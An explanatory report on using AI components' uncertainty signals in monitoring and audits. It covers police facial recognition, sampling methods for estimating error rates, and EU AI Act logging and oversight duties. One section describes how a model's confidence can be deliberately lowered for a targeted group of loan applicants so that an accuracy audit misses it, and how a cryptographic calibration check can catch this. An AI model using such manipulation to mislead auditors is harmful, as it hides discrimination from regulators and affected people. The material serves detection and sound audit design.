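The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found in November 2026 that the safeguard was unreliable. Some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Some acted on possible matches without enough other checks, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. This is consistent with automation bias, but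 in some cases the cause was simpler, because investigators couldn't weigh a match properly without knowing what kind of information it was.

Inspectors also found that users had uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. Those users needed a warning before the search, because they couldn't tell from a similarity score whether the problem was the face or the photograph. An image-quality check like those in the uncertainty wrapper could have helped more than a better similarity score.

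Police made 291,341 retrospective searches on the inspected system in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software. If the figures are comparable, searches now return possible matches even more often than before the threshold was raised. The inspectorate found that misunderstandings occur, but its findings don't show how often they lead to a wrong decision. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

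The government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a week before the inspectorate's report came out.

### What practitioners monitor

Evidence on how operators understand runtime signals is scarce outside such inspections. Naveed and colleagues included 36 blogs, white papers and similar sources in their review to capture the views of people who run these systems. They found that the literature often omits the problems practitioners face, and that it covers technical matters, such as accuracy and changes in the data, much more than fairness, privacy and other aspects of responsible use. The police case shows why that imbalance matters. A monitor that tracked only the overall false-match rate would have shown 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 and missed the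 9.9% rate for Black women.

The review by Naveed and colleagues describes what people publish about monitoring, which may differ from what they do. Companies that write about their tools have reason to describe the successes, and operators who have learned to ignore a dashboard are unlikely to report it. The review also cites an earlier review of AI monitoring in healthcare that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to do it.

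The team behind COMPOSER, a sepsis model, uses a dashboard that tracks the median of every input, such as a laboratory result, and shows whether it has moved outside the range seen in training. This can quickly reveal a broken data feed. To measure whether the model still works, the team checks every two weeks what share of sepsis cases it detected and what share of its alerts were correct. If either falls below a set level, the team retrains the model, though this had not happened by the time of the study.

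Many organisations can't do the second check in time, so they watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead, as Naveed and colleagues note. A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a screening programme may wait two years for a missed cancer to appear. When a suspect's photograph scores just below the threshold, the police may never learn of the miss, because the search gives them no name to investigate.

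## What an audit needs and what a logged signal adds

An auditor reviews a decision weeks or years later and can use only what the operator recorded and the outcomes that have become known since. How much a logged signal helps depends on what the auditor wants to establish.

### Three audit tasks and the records they need

| Task | Records needed | What the signal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct one decision | Input, output, time, signal, threshold in force, software versions, and what the operator saw and did | Shows why the system passed or deferred the case |
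| Measure the error rate | Output and signal for every decision, later outcomes, and how someone chose each case for checking | Helps choose which cases to check |
| Judge whether a decision was justified | All the records of that decision, the rule that applied, and the reasons and evidence behind it | Shows how doubtful the answer appeared at the time |

Suppose a cracked weld leaves the factory and the log records only "passed". The auditor can't tell whether the component reported high confidence, the threshold was too lenient or an operator overrode a warning. If the log records the score and the threshold separately, anyone can reapply the rule and check whether the system followed it. The log's version entry has to cover the filters and calibration as well as the model, because a change to either can alter the score for the same photograph.

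Whether a decision was justified doesn't depend on how it turned out. Under the weld competition's penalties, passing a weld with a 0.3% chance of a defect was reasonable even if that weld later cracked, provided the 0.3% was accurate. An auditor therefore needs to know what the operator could see at the time.

A confidence score also doesn't explain a decision. If a lender's model refuses an applicant with 91% confidence, that figure doesn't show whether the model relied on income, postcode or a typing error. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, describe a similar problem in British call centres, where software scores the sentiment of recorded calls. Union representatives told them that the scores can affect variable pay by up to 40%, yet workers can't see the criteria. Workers felt less negative about the software where a manager could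 correct its mistakes. Attaching an uncertainty to each score might help the manager choose which calls to replay, but it wouldn't show the worker why a call scored badly.

Even a full log may not be enough to answer the auditor's question. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, note that organisations rarely link logs systematically to the claims they make about their systems. If a supplier claims that at most 2% of passed welds are defective, someone else should be able to calculate that defect rate from the log, which requires outcomes for some of the passed welds.

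### Errors among the cases nobody checked

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the signal flags 100, of which 30 are wrong, and the other 900 contain another 20 errors. If reviewers check only the flagged cases, they will find 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, a rate of 3%, when the true rate is 5%.

Random checks of the passed cases fill this gap. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of them and finds no errors. The calculation behind the uncertainty wrapper's bounds, here at 95% confidence, gives the highest error rate p that this result leaves plausible:

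p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate among passed cases is below about 1%. One error in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.7%, where passing a weld becomes worthwhile under the competition's penalties, the auditor needs 427 checks without an error. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

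The result applies only to the whole group the auditor sampled. If a tenth of the passed welds come from the night shift, about 30 of the 300 checks will be of night-shift welds. Finding no errors in those 30 supports only an error rate below about 9.5%. An auditor who wants a 1% limit for the night shift needs 300 checks from that shift.

The auditor also has to either fix the number of checks in advance or use statistical methods that allow for looking at the results after every check. Otherwise, an auditor who stops when the results seem good enough will claim success too often. Some of these statistical methods can also use the component's signal to reduce the number of checks.

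### Letting predictions stand in for checks

The cheapest estimate of the error rate is the component's own, but it may be badly biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small set of checked cases to remove the bias:

estimate = average prediction for unchecked cases + average of (truth − prediction) for checked cases

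Suppose an auditor checks 500 of 10,000 welds at random and finds that the component was wrong on 27 of them, or 5.4%. The component's stated chance of error averages 3.4% on the checked welds and 3.0% on the unchecked ones. The estimated error rate is 3.0% + (5.4% − 3.4%) = 5.0%. It is lower than 5.4% because the higher stated chance of error on the checked welds suggests that they were slightly harder than the rest.

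The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, because any constant bias adds as much to the first term as it subtracts from the second. Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method could give wider confidence intervals than the checked cases alone, and avoids this by adjusting to the quality of the predictions. The version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies every prediction by a weight. With a weight of 0, the auditor ignores the predictions and reports the plain 5.4%.

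### Letting uncertainty choose what to check

An auditor can also check doubtful cases more often, as long as the calculation corrects for it. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use this estimator:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) · ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the predicted value for case i, yᵢ is the true value, πᵢ is the chance that the auditor checks the case, and ξᵢ is 1 if the auditor checks it and 0 otherwise. For an error rate, yᵢ is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right.

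To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the auditor of the 1,000 decisions sets every prediction to 0. An error found in a case that had a one-in-six chance of selection then counts as six errors, because for each such case checked, five on average go unchecked. The table compares three ways to allocate about 200 checks. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of errors. The true number is 50.

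| Plan | Flagged cases checked | Passed cases checked | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five of all cases | 20 | 180 | 14.1 |
| All flagged cases, one in nine passed | 100 | 100 | 12.6 |
| Half of flagged cases, one in six passed | 50 | 150 | 11.4 |

Under the last plan, an auditor who found 15 errors among the flagged cases and 3 among the passed ones would estimate 15 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 48 errors. Giving every case an equal chance of being checked would require about 278 checks for the same precision, so using the signal reduces the number of checks by 28%. Under the best plan, three-quarters of the checks still go to cases that the signal did not flag.

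Zrnic and Candès prove that the ideal chance of checking a case is proportional to the expected size of the model's error on it. Nobody knows that size in advance, so their method uses the model's uncertainty instead. In their tests, it needed about 70% to 85% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling for the same precision. Much of that saving came from using predictions at all. Compared with random sampling that also used predictions, the method needed about 25% fewer labels on a post-election survey, 20% to 25% fewer on protein data, and over 60% fewer on a census analysis of age and income. These were research datasets, and the savings in an audit would depend on how well the component's signal tracks its errors.

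A poor signal can make directed sampling worse than random sampling. Suppose an auditor trusts the signal so much that they give each passed case only a one-in-90 chance of a check. They check all 100 flagged cases and about 10 of the passed ones. Four times out of five, they find none of the 20 hidden errors and estimate a total of 30. Each hidden error they do find adds 90 to the estimate. The estimate is still correct on average over many audits, but its standard deviation is 42, about twice what it would be if the auditor checked 110 cases completely at random.

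Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, saw this happen on the same kind of survey data when they trained the predictive model on few examples. They blend the signal-based plan with one that gives every case an equal chance of being sampled, and rely less on the signal when it predicts errors badly. With enough data and a good estimate of the model's errors, the blend does at least as well as either plan alone. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also found the original method brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, so they learn the sampling plan from the data.

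All these methods need a record of each case's chance of being selected. If an inspector just picks welds that look suspicious, nobody can later work out how many unchecked errors each discovered error represents.

### Stopping early and weighing errors

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed a method that lets auditors look at the results after every check and stop when the estimate is precise enough. They tested it on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, each with a species label that an expert could confirm or correct. To measure the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, their method typically needed 603 expert checks. An earlier method that also allows stopping at any time needed 4,021.

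Before each check, the method predicts the remaining corrections and prioritizes groups where they are uncertain. It groups records by species label and camera station, so it doesn't need a confidence score from the classifier. As in active inference, wrong predictions require extra checks but don't invalidate the result.

The same records show that an error rate alone can mislead, because some errors matter more than others. Landowners can receive payments based on a biodiversity score, and the labelling errors had inflated that score by 65%, from 4.94 to 8.16. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common antelopes may barely change the score. Similarly, an auditor of welds would learn little from a 1% error rate without knowing how many of the errors were defective welds that the component had passed.

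An auditor may instead want to find the worst failures as quickly as possible. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for this. Suppose a supplier claims at least 90% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor picks a suspicious group, checks a random case from it, and can switch groups after each result. In one of the tests, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and, after each case, multiplies it by the probability of that result at a lower accuracy divided by its probability at the claimed accuracy. If the lower accuracy is 70%, each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Four wrong answers in eight checks bring the score to about 30. If the auditor rejects the claim only when the score reaches 20, the chance of rejecting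 a true claim is at most 5%, no matter when the auditor stops.

Eight checks can therefore be enough to refute the supplier. They can't measure the component's average accuracy, because the auditor chose them by searching for failures. Zhou and colleagues also warn that passing such an audit doesn't certify a system as reliable in every group unless the auditor's search would eventually have found a failure if one existed. A runtime signal can suggest where to look first, but an auditor who follows only the signal will miss groups in which the component is confidently wrong.

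### How a signal can mislead an auditor

A change of threshold can look like a change in quality. Suppose the component makes 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions. In January it flags 100 of those decisions, and reviewers find 30 errors. In February someone moves the threshold to clear a backlog, so the component flags only 50 decisions, and reviewers find 20 errors. Known errors have fallen by a third, but errors passed without review have risen from 20 to 30. Real thresholds can change this quickly. British police chiefs raised their face-matching threshold and lowered it again within about a month. A log of thresholds should show the old and new values, the time of the change, who made it and why.

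Whoever trains the model can also manipulate the signal. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for those applicants, then uses that uncertainty to justify sending them into a slow, demanding review. Regulators see few refusals, and an accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem because the model's most likely answer is as accurate as before.

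The researchers showed that this works on five datasets, including data on faces, incomes and loans. They lowered the model's confidence for groups that made up between 1% and 23% of cases, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the loan data, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model was right about 94% of the time for this group, both before and after the change. Rabanser's thesis adds that someone could manipulate uncertainty signals to hide errors.

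False doubt measurably worsens calibration, because the model is right far more often than its confidence scores imply. The effect can look small in an overall average. For the loan model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, which many auditors would still accept, but the gap was 11% within the band of confidence scores that the manipulation targeted. An auditor should therefore check each band separately.

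A lender may refuse to hand over its model for such a test, or may submit an honest model's scores in its place. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The check has four steps:

1. The provider commits to a model, so that it can't swap in another one during the test.
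2. It runs that model on a set of reference cases with known answers and proves that the outputs really came from it.
3. It sorts the cases into bands by confidence and computes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, again with proof.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a published limit.

The time and communication required depend on the size of the model. At the reported speeds, 1,000 loan records would take about 7 minutes, while 1,000 face photographs would take almost four days and require more than a terabyte of communication.

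The reference cases also have to include enough members of the targeted group. The manipulation became much harder to detect as the researchers removed those people from the reference data. An auditor who doesn't suspect that the lender is targeting young home-improvement borrowers may have too few of them in the test. A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. Because the proof covers only the committed model on the reference cases, the auditor needs separate assurance that the lender uses the same model for real applicants.

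If a loan review deters applicants from borrowing, nobody learns whether they would have repaid. The lender's records therefore contain few repayment outcomes for the people it treated worst, and cryptography cannot recover the missing ones.

### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". Four of its articles are directly relevant to runtime signals and audits.

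| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its life, to help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Whether the log includes a confidence score, a threshold or the eventual outcome |
| 13 | Instructions state the system's accuracy and limitations and help deployers interpret its outputs and logs | Whether each output comes with a measure of uncertainty |
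| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it | How to show that they do this well in practice |
| 26 | Deployers give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep logs under their control for at least six months | Whether anyone checks a random sample of outputs |

These duties do not apply yet. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amending law that changed the timetable, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

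Article 12 sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. It doesn't have to include inputs that produced no match, so an auditor with only this minimum record could investigate false matches but not missed ones.

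Six months may also be too short to measure errors. A missed breast cancer can take two years to appear, and a bad loan can take even longer, so a deployer could lawfully delete the log before anyone knew which decisions were wrong. Other laws may require longer storage, and Article 26 itself calls for a period suited to the system's purpose.

The requirement for human oversight is similarly open-ended. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the rules call for a competent person with authority but don't say who that is or how a company should ensure it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a related point in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers of automated decisions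 to have enough information and independence to form their own view instead of simply adopting the system's. It also recommends an AI bill and an independent oversight body, but these are proposals to the government, not current law.

Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on their view. A log could provide some evidence on each of these points by recording whether the reviewer saw the component's answer and confidence before forming an opinion, how long the review took, and how often each reviewer disagreed. A reviewer who accepts 500 answers in a row after four seconds each probably isn't reviewing them. Crick also says that the person affected by a decision needs to know that AI played a part, to understand enough to challenge it, and to have somewhere to take the challenge. A confidence score in the operator's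 log helps that person only if someone discloses and explains it.

*DIN SPEC 91527* (Weimer, Meyer-Vitali and colleagues, 2025), a German technical document, deals with runtime signals more directly. It lists methods and metrics for detecting when an AI component's performance gets worse during use, from causes such as faulty updates, worn sensors, changed lighting and shifts in the meaning of a concept. Users choose thresholds for their own application, and crossing one should trigger a re-evaluation or maintenance. The document excludes monitoring for cybersecurity, and its title limits it to "non-adversarial" degradation, so it would cover oil on a camera lens but not a lender that deliberately raises its model's uncertainty.

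The aviation industry aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours on large transport aircraft, according to Valentin and colleagues. Supporting that figure by observation alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, by the arithmetic used above for 300 checks. Testing can't cover that many hours, so the proposed guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency combines runtime monitoring with evidence about how engineers built and trained the model. The monitoring logs can show that the system rejected unsuitable images in flight, but they can't establish a failure rate that low.

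### Whether a signal is audit evidence

*Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020) makes the most direct case for signals. Companies often buy a model as an online service and can't inspect its internals or training data. The researchers add a second, smaller network that takes the same input and estimates how variable the bought model's probabilities should be. They argue that the resulting uncertainty score makes the black box "auditable for the accuracy risk", because a company can see which answers are doubtful and reject them. Unlike the uncertainty wrappers based on readable conditions such as rain, this one learns its score directly from the input.

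They tested the idea on models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, giving each model a different kind of review from those it was trained on. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of answers raised accuracy among the rest by 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points, somewhat less than the "4 to 8 points" in the paper's conclusion. The score also ranked errors better than the entropy of the bought model's own probabilities.

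A company could rely on the score much more in some cases than in others. A model trained on electronics reviews was right on 90.4% of music reviews, and the published accuracies imply that the rejected tenth contained about 54% of its errors. A model trained on music reviews was right on 79.9% of electronics reviews. The rejected tenth contained only about 25% of its errors, and 16.7% of the accepted answers were still wrong. The researchers could measure this difference because they had the correct label for every review; a log of uncertainty scores alone would not have revealed it.

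Training the second network also required labelled reviews from the new domain. A company with thousands of such labels could estimate the bought model's error rate directly. The wrapper adds an estimate of which answers are likely to be wrong, which helps an operator decide which ones to reject and an auditor choose which cases to check.

Lupo and colleagues argue for signals on the basis of scale, contending that periodic, document-based audits can't keep up with AI agents that act fast and change often. They propose an approach borrowed from cybersecurity, which turns evidence from many tools into a continuous stream of pass-or-fail results and combines these into an overall status for a system or organisation. They reviewed 13 existing audit frameworks and found that they lacked the automation this would require. The approach would quickly reveal that a monitor had stopped working or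 that someone had switched off a log. However, a check that the monitor is running can keep passing while the component makes confident mistakes, so some of the results have to come from checking outcomes.

An audit also needs independence, which a supplier's signal can't provide. The supplier chooses how to compute the score, often sets the first threshold, and may choose data that make both look good. Rabanser and colleagues allow two versions of their calibration check. If the auditor collects the reference cases, the provider can't make the test easier, but gathering cases the provider has never seen costs more. If the provider supplies them, the check is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust that the cases represent the people the system serves. The same choice arises with random checks of passed welds. A factory can save money by having its own inspectors do the checks, as long as someone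 else draws the sample and re-inspects some of the parts.
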